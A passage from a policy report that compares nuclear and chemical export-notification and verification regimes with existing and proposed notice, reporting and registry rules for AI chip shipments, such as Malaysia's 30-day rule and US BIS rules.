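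The team used simulated reports, so the prototype does not show how much manual work the IAEA would save. Tolerances also carry a risk, because somebody who knows the permitted difference in mass can steal less than that from each shipment. The team set out to test a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter unnoticed, but found that ordinary software could also provide the scores and immediate matching attempts.

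### Applying the procedure to a rack of chips

For AI chips, the counterpart of packing is the end of factory testing. The American rack with 72 accelerators is then still connected to power and cooling, so the builder's staff can display its serial numbers. An inspector can compare them with the notice and watch a short computing job run. After the rack is crated, someone would have to unpack and reconnect it to repeat the check. A chip notice should therefore give the date and place of final testing and crating, and its deadline should be counted from that date.

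Another easy time to check the shipment is when technicians in Malaysia first switch the rack on. The data center could read the serial numbers from the machines and report them to its own government without first seeing the exporter's list. This would be better than the nuclear system, in which receivers often start from the shipper's figures. Reading the numbers from the machines would also expose non-working replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme, unless the data center was part of the fraud.

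Serial numbers on AI chips would remove some of the IAEA's main difficulties. The manufacturer assigns the number and the buyer has no reason to invent another, which largely avoids the problem of the two parties using different names for the same batch. Nobody would have to weigh the chips or round the figures. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, sought a similar benefit in nuclear reporting by linking batch names to container identification numbers.

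The rules would still have to specify the unit of reporting. If the exporter lists 72 accelerators and the data center reports one rack, the software will fail to match them, just as it does when a power station renames a batch. Both sides should report each accelerator's identifying number, which would also make it possible to trace an accelerator after a technician moves it to a different server. Clerks would still enter wrong country codes, and some companies would report late. A designer should expect a backlog of unmatched recent shipments even if nobody is smuggling, and provide staff to work through it before accusing anyone.

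## Voluntary nuclear export reports, from INFCIRC/207 to Annex II

The procedure that South Korea followed for its fuel applies only to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) do not have these agreements, although they supply much of the world's nuclear trade. If the South Korean factory buys enriched uranium from an American company, South Korea must report the import to the IAEA, but the treaty does not oblige the United States to report the export. If South Korea hid the delivery, the IAEA would have no American report to compare with South Korea's accounts.

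The five governments filled most of this gap by promising to report their exports. Inspections in the supplier countries could not fill it. According to an archived Nuclear Regulatory Commission page from 2012, more than 265 licensed American facilities were eligible for IAEA safeguards. The IAEA had selected four of them, and only those four were sending it nuclear material accounts.

### The letters to the IAEA

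The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States first promised to report nuclear exports and imports to the IAEA in letters dated 10 July 1974. The IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*, known as INFCIRC/207, records that France sent a similar letter in February 1984 and China in November 1991. Neither country had yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a supplier could take part in the reporting without being a party to the treaty.

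Six weeks after the first letters, the same three governments and several others wrote to the IAEA about the conditions they would attach to nuclear exports. Under the memoranda in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), a supplier had to satisfy itself that safeguards would cover what it sold to states outside the treaty, but it did not have to tell the IAEA about the sale.

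China's letter, which the IAEA circulated in full, is short enough to serve as a template. China promised to report exports of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, for peaceful purposes, to any state without nuclear weapons. For fuel enriched to 4 percent, one effective kilogram is 625 kilograms of uranium. The notice would normally reach the IAEA at least ten days before export. It would describe the material, name the organisations preparing and receiving it and, if possible, give its expected quantity and composition. China would confirm the actual quantity, composition and date promptly after shipment.

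China therefore promised both an advance notice and an after-the-fact report for each export. With the advance notice, the IAEA knows to expect a delivery and can ask the importing state about the arrangements. The later report provides the figures for matching exports with imports. Without it, a cancelled shipment would look like a missing import, and a late change in quantity would look like a discrepancy.

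The ten days are counted back from the date of export. If the South Korean factory had followed China's terms when it packed its fuel on 3 May and shipped it on 17 May, the notice could have arrived on 7 May, after the containers were closed. China did not offer in its letter to let inspectors check the material anyway. But it did promise more than INFCIRC/153 requires of an exporter in one respect. If a second country was going to process the material before sending it to a third, the notice would also name the final country and recipient. A Chinese notice about uranium bound for the South Korean factory would therefore have to name the power station in the Emirates.

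For imports, China promised only to report as soon as possible after receipt. The promise covered amounts above one effective kilogram that had been under IAEA safeguards in the exporting country. These reports help catch a state that claims to have exported material to China but has kept it.

Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, write that the five states' reports made it possible to match shipments from nuclear-weapon states and to check whether importers had declared everything. All five states later made the promises legally binding in their voluntary offer agreements, under which they accept IAEA safeguards at some civilian facilities. But the promises covered trade with states that had no nuclear weapons. A shipment from Russia to the United States would fall outside China's formula, as would anything that either country kept at home.

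### A duty on companies

A government can keep such a promise only if its companies tell it what they plan to ship. The American rule, 10 CFR 75.43, dates from July 1980. It refers to US safeguards agreements, not to the 1974 letter, but it covers the same kinds of trade as China's letter. Paragraph (b) requires notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before an export, with a threshold of one effective kilogram, whether the material goes directly or through another country.

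As under INFCIRC/153, shipments to the same country are counted together. This rule counts those the company expects to make within 90 days. Suppose a company plans to send Japan three consignments of 400 kilograms of 4 percent enriched uranium within 90 days. Each is 0.64 effective kilograms and would not require notice on its own. Together they come to 1.92 effective kilograms, so the company must give notice of all three.

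Under paragraph (c), a company must give advance notice of imports above the same threshold if the material was under IAEA safeguards in the country it came from. This is stricter than China's promise to report imports after receipt. An importer may not know exactly what the foreign seller will load, so under the eCFR text it must give notice "to the fullest extent possible on the basis of available information".

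### What Iraq had imported

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but reports on nuclear material were not enough to reveal its weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that Iraq had properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and had not misused it. The secret programme used concentrate from Iraq's own plant, which had made more than 100 tons. The agreement did not require Iraq to report this concentrate because it was not yet pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment.

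Iraq also bought foreign equipment, including centrifuge components, uranium conversion equipment, and high-voltage power supplies for machines that separate isotopes with magnets. No supplier had to notify the IAEA of these sales. A report of centrifuge components going to Iraq would have been a serious warning, because Iraq had declared only two research reactors and a fuel laboratory.

Supplier reports would still have covered only part of the trade. Some of Iraq's purchasing was clandestine, and a company evading its government's export controls will not report the sale. Goodman and Stern add that Iraq bought dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses and was not on the suppliers' main control list. Several governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme in the year before the war but did not tell the IAEA.

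### From a broad proposal to a voluntary scheme

In January 1992 the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states report their exports, imports, production and stocks of sensitive equipment. Inspectors would confirm that imported items had arrived and were being used as declared. The member states on the IAEA's Board of Governors cut the plan back over the following year.

| Text | Equipment exports | Equipment imports | Production | Checks by inspectors |
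|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine |
| May 1992 proposal | Yes | Yes | No | Only to clear up inconsistencies |
| February 1993 scheme | Yes, voluntarily | No | No | No new rights of access |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Yes, every quarter | On request | Scale of some manufacturing | Only to resolve questions |

Canada doubted that verification would be worth its cost. Japan objected that equipment reports would require significant changes to national law, and India pointed to the difficulty of collecting information from manufacturers. The United States had suggested using a list of items drawn up by supplier countries, but Mexico thought this ignored the interests of importing countries.

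In February 1993 the Board endorsed a voluntary scheme under which participating states would report imports and exports of nuclear material, and exports of listed equipment and of other reactor materials such as heavy water. The scheme used the suppliers' list, though only "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience". The United States wanted later changes to the suppliers' list to take effect automatically unless a participating government objected within six months. Developing countries insisted that the Board approve each change, and they prevailed. According to Goodman and Stern, the Board has updated the scheme's list only twice, in 1994 and 1996.

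### Export reports under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol turned the equipment reports into a legal duty for states that accept it. Under Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a state must report every export of an item in Annex II, which lists equipment and non-nuclear material specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The report gives the item's identity, quantity, export date and intended location of use in the receiving country. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

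An importing state has to confirm the details only if the IAEA asks, and it then has 60 days to answer. If a South Korean company ships a reactor pressure vessel to the United Arab Emirates on 4 January 2027, South Korea can report the export as late as 30 May. If the IAEA asks the Emirates for confirmation that day, the answer is due by 29 July, almost seven months after the vessel left. That delay is tolerable for a vessel that takes years to install in a reactor, but too long for an AI rack, which could be running within weeks.

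The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify these reports. Its analysts compare them with other states' declarations and with published trade data. If the comparison suggests an unreported export, the IAEA can ask the state in writing for an explanation. It can then ask to visit places including those where a state has confirmed an import, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. At those import locations, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and examine shipping records. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

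An exporter's report can be valuable even if the importer has not accepted a duty to report. Goodman and Stern give the example of a state with an Additional Protocol that exports equipment to a state without one. The IAEA learns about equipment in the importing state that it might not have heard of otherwise. But it cannot use the Protocol to require the importer to confirm the transfer, so it has only the exporter's account.

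### How many states report, and how fully

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually sent letters, but this took 17 years. The 1993 scheme did worse. Goodman and Stern cite the IAEA's safeguards report for 2022, which recorded that 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part but few had submitted reports. They attribute this to the Additional Protocol, since a state that must report under the Protocol has little reason to report again voluntarily. This seems right for many of the 35, but it cannot explain missing reports from any state without a Protocol. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, was already warning in 1997 that not all states participated.

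The Protocol reached more countries, and by March 2009 it was in force in 90 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including all five nuclear-weapon states, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Among the parties where it was not in force, only Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico had more than one nuclear facility. At the end of 2024, 31 states had comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

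Some states accepted only part of the Protocol. China and Russia limited their commitments to activities connected with states without nuclear weapons. India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed to report its exports of Annex II items (IAEA 2014).

These figures show how many governments promised to report, not how many exports they reported. There is less evidence on how complete the reports were. Goodman and Stern write that comparing export and import declarations has helped to detect anomalies, and that timelines built partly from trade data have sometimes contradicted what the IAEA had been told. Some declarations were therefore wrong or incomplete, but Goodman and Stern do not say what share.

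A state can also report everything on the list and still leave out important equipment, because the list is old. Annex II reproduces the 1993 scheme's list as it stood in the mid-1990s and has not changed since, while the suppliers have revised their own list many times, most recently in 2019. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) identifies electrorefiners, which are used to reprocess spent fuel, among the gaps. The Board can amend the annex without renegotiating the Protocol, but only after receiving advice from a working group open to all member states, and the Board had never convened one. An advisory committee set up in 2005 considered updating the annexes, among other proposals, but could not agree on any recommendation in two years.

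### A supplier pledge for AI chips

The United States and a few other governments whose companies make accelerators or servers could start reporting exports without waiting for a treaty. Each could write a letter like China's. For the rack going to Malaysia, the American government would send a notice ten days before export, giving the number of accelerators and the name of the data center. After shipment it would confirm the date and the 72 serial numbers. If a server builder in a third country was going to install the chips first, the notice would name the builder and the final customer.

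The United States already collects much of this information in customs filings, so the extra work for exporters might be small. Deciding who would receive the reports is harder. In 1974 the IAEA already had staff to process reports and was receiving compulsory import reports from states under comprehensive safeguards. Nuclear suppliers' voluntary export reports supplemented those. Chip suppliers' reports would have no such record to supplement, because no country is required to report its chip imports.

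If Malaysia did not report the import, the American report would still show where the rack was supposed to go, but not whether it arrived. Without import reports, it would also be hard to detect if the American government left out a sensitive sale to an ally. Analysts could look for large omissions by comparing the reports with trade statistics and chip companies' published sales, much as the IAEA uses trade data, but a few missing racks would be too small a share of those totals to notice.

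Suppliers could get more confirmations by asking for them as part of the sale, as South Korea would have to do if it sold fuel to an American power station. An American exporter could require the data center to have its own government confirm the chips' serial numbers within, say, three months. This would not help with chips that smugglers buy through a front company, because the first buyer might truthfully confirm delivery and resell the chips a week later.

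Export reports also would not cover a country that makes its own chips, as Iraq made its own uranium concentrate. Suppliers worried about this could add chipmaking machines to the list. They should also settle at the start how the list will change. The list the IAEA's Board adopted for convenience in 1993 became part of a legal instrument four years later with little debate, and it has hardly changed since. Chip designs change much faster than reactor parts, so the automatic updating the United States proposed in 1993, with six months for objections, would suit accelerators better than a list that needs a vote for every new model.

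## Notice rules for AI chips in law and in treaty proposals

No government has made a pledge like China's that covers AI chips, but some national laws already require companies to report chip movements. Malaysia introduced a 30-day notice rule in July 2025 that looks much like the rule for Schedule 1 chemicals. The United States relies mainly on licences but requires notices or reports under some licence exceptions. In every case the company reports to a single government.

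| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers the duty | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, July 2025 | The person moving the chips, to the Strategic Trade Secretariat | Knowledge or suspicion of a weapons-related use | 30 days before the chips move | The Secretariat decides whether the chips need a permit |
| United States, 2023 licence exception | The exporter, to BIS | Export of certain less powerful chips to China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | 25 days before export | BIS clears the export or requires a licence |
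| United States, January 2026 | The exporter, to BIS | Application to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau | Before BIS grants a licence | BIS decides case by case, and a laboratory checks each shipment |
| United States, November 2026 | The exporter, reexporter or transferor, to BIS | Chips for a US-headquartered recipient in one of five countries | No deadline in the rule's summary | The transfer needs no licence |

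### Malaysia's 30-day notice

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) introduced its rule on 14 July 2025 with a public statement and a directive, which differ on who must report. The statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), immediately required a permit for every export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips. (Transshipment means moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to their destination.) The ministry cites section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. But section 12 applies only if a person knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will misuse the goods or use them for a "restricted activity".

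The directive contains the same condition. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a restricted activity is work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a deal with anyone engaged in such work. On a plain reading, a company that has no reason to suspect such a use does not have to notify anyone. The firm adds that the ministry might still insist on notices for all advanced chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie interprets the condition the same way, but leaves open how closely the ministry will examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

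The lawyers' reading is probably right, because the ministry's statement cites no power other than section 12. A company that relied on that reading would still be taking a risk, since the ministry has publicly taken the broader view and the penalties are heavy. A deliberate breach carries a fine of up to 20 million ringgit for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The maximums are halved for a breach without intent or knowledge.

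Suppose the Malaysian data center sells its rack to a buyer in Indonesia and plans to ship it on 1 June 2027. If the data center suspects a weapons-related use, it must email an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat by 2 May. The Secretariat replies by email on whether the sale needs a permit, and if so, the data center must apply for one before shipping. According to Baker McKenzie, the application must include a reexport licence from the country the chips came from and an export-control classification from the manufacturer. The data center therefore needs its American licence first, and the whole process could take much longer than 30 days. If the data center suspects nothing, then on the lawyers' reading it still needs the American licence but does not have to tell the Secretariat.

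A duty to give notice only on suspicion will produce few notices, because most honest exporters have nothing to suspect and smugglers would incriminate themselves by filing. The Secretariat could not use these notices to keep an inventory of chips, because it would not hear about ordinary sales. A missing notice would also prove little, unlike one for a Schedule 1 chemical, because a prosecutor would first have to show that the exporter had grounds for suspicion.

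The two Malaysian documents also differ on which chips the rule covers. The ministry's statement is about chips of US origin, but the directive applies to chips from any country if they meet its technical specifications. The specifications largely follow the American categories and use the same unit, TPP. The directive excludes, for example, integrated circuits with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers. Because the categories are similar, exporters can largely reuse the classification they already need for a US licence.

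MITI presented the rule as a way to close gaps while Malaysia considered adding AI chips to its control list. Listing them would remove the uncertainty, because listed goods need a permit whether or not anyone suspects misuse. Malaysia was still treating the chips as unlisted a year later, in July 2026, when it reported the measure to the World Trade Organization. The WTO (2026) entry doesn't settle which exporters have to report. It describes the measure as non-automatic licensing of exports, so officials can refuse permission, which sounds like the general permit requirement in the ministry's statement. But it also defines unlisted items as goods that may be used in a restricted activity.

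### The American notice for less powerful chips

The United States created an advance notice requirement for chips before Malaysia did. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023, included a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets companies export certain less powerful chips without a licence if they meet certain conditions. Exporters must notify BIS 25 days before sending these chips to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The exception does not cover the most powerful data-center chips.

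American officials use the 25 days to decide whether the export can go ahead or needs a licence. This gives the waiting period a clearer purpose than the 30 days for Schedule 1 chemicals, during which the Technical Secretariat has no decision to make. But because BIS can respond to a notice by requiring a licence, the exception works more like a quick form of prior consent than advance notice. An international body could adopt the 25 days without the power to refuse, but it would then need another reason to make exporters wait.

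The Notified Advanced Computing exception has probably survived BIS's later changes. The largest of these was the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had published that rule in January 2025, under the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from May 2025 and the rest from January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that the repeal removed several licence exceptions that the Diffusion Rule had created. Notified Advanced Computing is older than the rule, so the repeal would not have removed it automatically.

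Under worldwide licensing, BIS would have received a licence application, or a claim to an exception, for most exports of advanced chips. Without it, an American company can generally send a rack of these chips to a German-owned data center in Germany without a licence, and BIS's only record of the sale may be the customs filing.

The eighteen months between the announcement and the formal repeal also left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 to resolve one such doubt. BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, wherever the chips were going. If a Chinese company owned the data center in Malaysia, the rack would need a licence. A chip notice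 should therefore name the recipient's ultimate parent company as well as the delivery address.

### Conditions on each shipment to China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy of presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips to China and Macau. It now considers each application on its merits if the chips are no more advanced than Nvidia's H200 or its equivalents and were already on sale in the United States (BIS, 2026). The exporter must also certify that there is enough supply for American customers.

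One condition caps an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A company that has shipped 40,000 units of a chip to American customers, for example, can send at most 20,000 to China and Macau. To check this, BIS would need running totals for both markets. Notices of individual exports would supply only the total for China and Macau, because domestic sales don't appear in export filings.

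The condition that an independent laboratory must check every shipment before export also, in effect, gives a private company advance notice, because the exporter has to tell the laboratory about each shipment before it leaves to arrange the check. The laboratory confirms that the chips have the capabilities and functions that the exporter described in its licence application. It would notice, for example, if the exporter had packed a more powerful model than BIS had approved. The condition does not set a number of days between the check and export, so a quick laboratory need not delay the shipment much.

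The laboratory cannot tell what happens to the chips after they arrive, so BIS relies on the Chinese customer, which must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users in China and several other countries. These conditions would complement a transfer notification because they cover people who can use the chips without taking delivery of them.

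### Reports in place of a licence

The American rule of November 2026 requires exporters to report some sales even when there is no suspicion. Its licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. If an American cloud company owned the data center in Malaysia, the exporter could send the rack there without a licence but would have to report the sale.

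The reporting duty can also apply after the rack is delivered. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, the reexporter and the transferor must report. A transferor is a company that passes the chips to a new user, or puts them to a new use, inside the same foreign country. If the American cloud company later sold the rack to another American company in Malaysia, it would presumably have to report the sale. The CWC has no comparable duty for chemicals transferred within the receiving country.

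The rule requires advance notice only if its reports are due before shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no deadline in its summary. The rule amends Part 743 of the export regulations, which contains BIS's special reporting duties. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes an existing duty in that part, a quarterly report connected with certain chip designers. If BIS chose the same timing for the new reports, they would come after shipment, and a rack that left on 4 January 2027 could run in Malaysia for weeks before BIS learned of it.

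Quarterly reports would still help BIS learn which American companies hold chips in the five countries, but they would not give anyone a chance to inspect a rack before it is packed. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could change its terms.

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and made it effective on 19 November, when some chips were presumably already on their way to the five countries. The rule therefore gives certain shipments in transit a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. A new advance-notice requirement would have the same problem on its first day, because nobody could give 14 or 30 days' notice of chips that had already shipped. Its drafters would have to exempt those shipments or accept late notice for them.

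### Transfers in which the hardware stays put

The November rule also requires a licence for chips that will serve companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries from data centers elsewhere. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy. BIS largely kept its view of remote access and applied the new requirement to the hardware.

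The American company selling the rack therefore has to ask the data center about its customers and its other sites as well as its location. BIS adds together the computing at "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP by dividing the chips between two such buildings. The rule also applies to American chips built into foreign-made servers. Morrison Foerster notes that reexporters cannot avoid it by arguing that the American parts make up only a small share of the product's value.

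A data center can come under the rule without receiving new hardware. If it begins serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer to obtain a licence. US export law treats a change of end use inside a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the hardware doesn't move. Data centers that already provided such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

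A notification system that used the American definition of a transfer would receive notices that a rack was moving to a new address and notices that a rack at the same address had a new class of customer. Inspectors could check a move by reading serial numbers, but they would need contracts or usage records to check a change in the class of customer. It would be clearer to use separate forms and to keep the word "transfer" for changes of holder or place.

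### What Malaysia could not learn from its own rule

With the November rule, BIS put pressure on the governments of the five countries as well as on exporters, warning that it would consider import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had a lot to lose because it had attracted nearly 100 billion US dollars of investment in data centers since 2021. It soon announced that data centers there had to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

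Enforcing the rules proved difficult. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia had asked the United States who was importing the chips. Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling because they lacked proper records on chip customers in the country.

By then Malaysia had had its own notice rule for more than sixteen months. Even full compliance could not have revealed the missing names, because the rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not chips that arrive and stay. A data center that bought 10,000 accelerators and kept them would not have had to file a notice.

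BIS had the export filings but its inspectors could not enter Malaysian buildings at will, while Malaysia could send inspectors but did not know which buildings to visit. The quickest remedy would be for BIS to send Malaysia a copy of each export record, with the recipient's name and the serial numbers. Malaysian officials could then visit the data center and count the chips. A separate Malaysian requirement to report imports would take longer to set up but would be better at catching fraud, because BIS could compare two independent reports of the same delivery.

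### Registries in the proposals

Researchers who propose international rules for AI have focused mostly on who holds each chip, and less on when a company should report a movement. Shavit (2023) made an early case for tracking chips in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way for governments to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and the developer would keep records of the training run. An inspector could then retrieve snapshots from some of the chips and compare them with the records.

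A developer could defeat this scheme by training on chips that the inspectors did not know about. Shavit therefore added monitoring of the supply chain, so that nobody could secretly amass a large number of chips. Inspectors need a reliable list of chips and their owners from which to choose a sample. If a company owned 12,000 chips and the list showed 10,000, the inspectors could never pick any of the other 2,000. They would not need to know in advance when each chip would leave the factory.

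The same is true of the registries proposed in 2025 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Either registry could work with after-the-fact reports, as the IAEA's accounts do. If a government also wanted inspectors to see a rack before it left, it would have to add a separate deadline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* ties updates to sales, so its registry also would not record a rack that a company moved between its own data centers.

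*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on verification after chips are installed. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. None of the six is a duty to report shipments, but with notice of a shipment, inspectors would know where a new rack was going and could attach their monitoring devices before anyone used it. A whistleblower at a server builder might also reveal a shipment that the company had not reported.

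Avellar and Grunewald's doubts about tracing every chip through distributors and resellers apply most strongly to a registry that relies on old invoices. A new filing duty on each seller would create new records, though small resellers would probably file them least reliably.

### A draft treaty with a 14-day notice

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than the registry proposals by setting a notice period. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published the draft in 2025. Governments would have to notify the treaty's technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, whether within a country or between countries. The transfer could go ahead only if the body had been given a chance to observe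 it. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving governments would also have to coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt of the chips. In an emergency, a government could move the chips first, notify the body as soon as practicable and let it check afterwards.

Under the draft, governments would keep large groups of chips in declared facilities where the technical body could monitor them. Chips in transit would be outside that monitoring, so a journey would be a good opportunity to swap or steal them. Unlike a registry, the notice would let inspectors watch the chips leave one facility and arrive at another, which would make swapping or stealing them much harder.

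The draft sets the same two-week notice period as INFCIRC/153 but counts it back from the transfer, not from packing. Inspectors could therefore be notified on time and still arrive after the crate was closed, unless the treaty's detailed rules treated packing as part of the transfer.

The draft is stricter than INFCIRC/153 about delay, because a transfer cannot go ahead until the technical body has had an opportunity to observe. This requirement probably does not give the body a veto, because a transfer could still go ahead if the body received proper notice and chose not to send anyone. But a dispute over whether inspectors had a fair chance to attend, for instance because their visas arrived late, could delay a transfer well beyond the fourteen days.

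## Choosing between notice before and notice after shipment

Notice before shipment burdens an exporter more than a report afterwards, so it is worth requiring only if officials can use the extra time. Suppose an international inspectorate learns on 1 March 2027 that an exporter will crate the rack of 72 accelerators on 31 March and fly it to Malaysia. The inspectorate could use the 30 days in five ways.

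| Action | Could it wait until after delivery? | What it needs besides notice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the serial numbers and run a test at the factory | Only in part, because inspectors would see what arrived and not what left | A right to enter the factory |
| Seal the crate | No | A right to enter and attach seals |
| Check the recipient | Yes, but the recipient would already have the chips | Nothing for a search of company records, but permission for a site visit |
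| Ask the Malaysian government about the sale | Yes, but again the chips would be there | A duty on Malaysia to answer |
| Ask the exporter to wait | No | Nothing for a request, but a legal power to insist |

A duty to give notice does not create any of the powers in the last column. The IAEA can enter a fuel factory only because its safeguards agreements allow it to, and neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can hold up a shipment. A chip inspectorate would gain little from advance notice if it had no access to factories and no government willing to act on its warnings.

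Ten days would probably be enough for a factory visit, provided the deadline runs from crating. Fourteen would leave some time for getting visas and scheduling an inspector. Thirty would mainly help with correspondence between governments, and may not be enough for that. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister et al., 2025) found that governments can take from several months to more than a year to resolve a mismatch in their chemical trade records, and that some never answer a query.

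Slow mail can use up much of the notice period. According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), governments often sent classified declarations to The Hague by diplomatic pouch, the sealed mail that embassies carry, and delivery took several weeks. A 14-day notice sent that way could arrive after the rack of AI chips it describes. The OPCW has offered a secure electronic channel since 2014. Chip rules would need such a channel, and a named official in each country to answer queries, before the difference between 14 and 30 days' notice mattered much.

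### Yearly totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses reports made after shipment for its less strictly controlled chemicals. These are Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities. Companies report their trade to their own government, which adds it up by chemical and partner country and declares the totals to the OPCW in the first quarter of the next year. The OPCW's Secretariat compares each exporter's total with the importer's, and in the summer it writes to governments about mismatches. The Secretariat might not have asked about a January 2023 shipment until the summer of 2024, about a year and a half later.

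The two totals usually disagree. The OPCW reported discrepancies in 567 (70 percent) of the 807 transfers above the reporting thresholds that states declared for 2023. The discrepancies involved 89 states. Each "transfer" in this count is a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, which may include many shipments.

| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share |
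|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 767 | 517 | 67% |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). Vestergaard and colleagues, who worked on a Stimson Center project, put the share for 2023 at 75 percent, using a figure the OPCW sent them in January 2025. The OPCW published its lower count ten months later, and states may have corrected some declarations in between.

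The Secretariat counts a discrepancy only if the gap exceeds the threshold for the chemical, which is 30 tonnes for anything on Schedule 3. There were 370 Schedule 3 discrepancies for 2016, so the gaps added up to more than 11,100 tonnes. Most of the known causes are clerical or legal, so this total does not mean that 11,100 tonnes of chemicals were missing.

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes these causes for the officials who trace them. Drafting errors are among the most frequent. A clerk may enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a discrepancy in both years, because the exporter counts it in one year and the importer in the next.

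Declarations can also fail to match because the two states identify the same chemicals differently. In one of the OPCW's illustrations, the exporting state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's registry number, while the importing state declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals are the same, but the comparison produces three discrepancies. Vestergaard and colleagues identify these ingredients as flame retardants common in plastics and textiles. Several governments told them that mixtures were a leading cause of mismatches.

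Declared exports and imports can differ even when every company follows its national rules. Suppose two governments require reports only from companies that trade at least a tonne of a chemical in a year. An importer that buys small lots from several exporters will pass the threshold, while some of those exporters will not. In one OPCW example, one state declares exports of 1.2 tonnes and the other declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. Companies inside a customs union such as the European Union may also fail to report sales to other member countries, because the goods don't go through customs.

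Other mismatches come from confusion about where the chemical went. Some companies report the country that signed the contract or sent the payment, or a country that the chemical only passed through. Some governments compile their declarations from export permits, so they may count shipments that companies cancelled after getting a permit. A government can also recheck its figures and find no error, which leaves the mismatch unexplained.

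### Timing or totals

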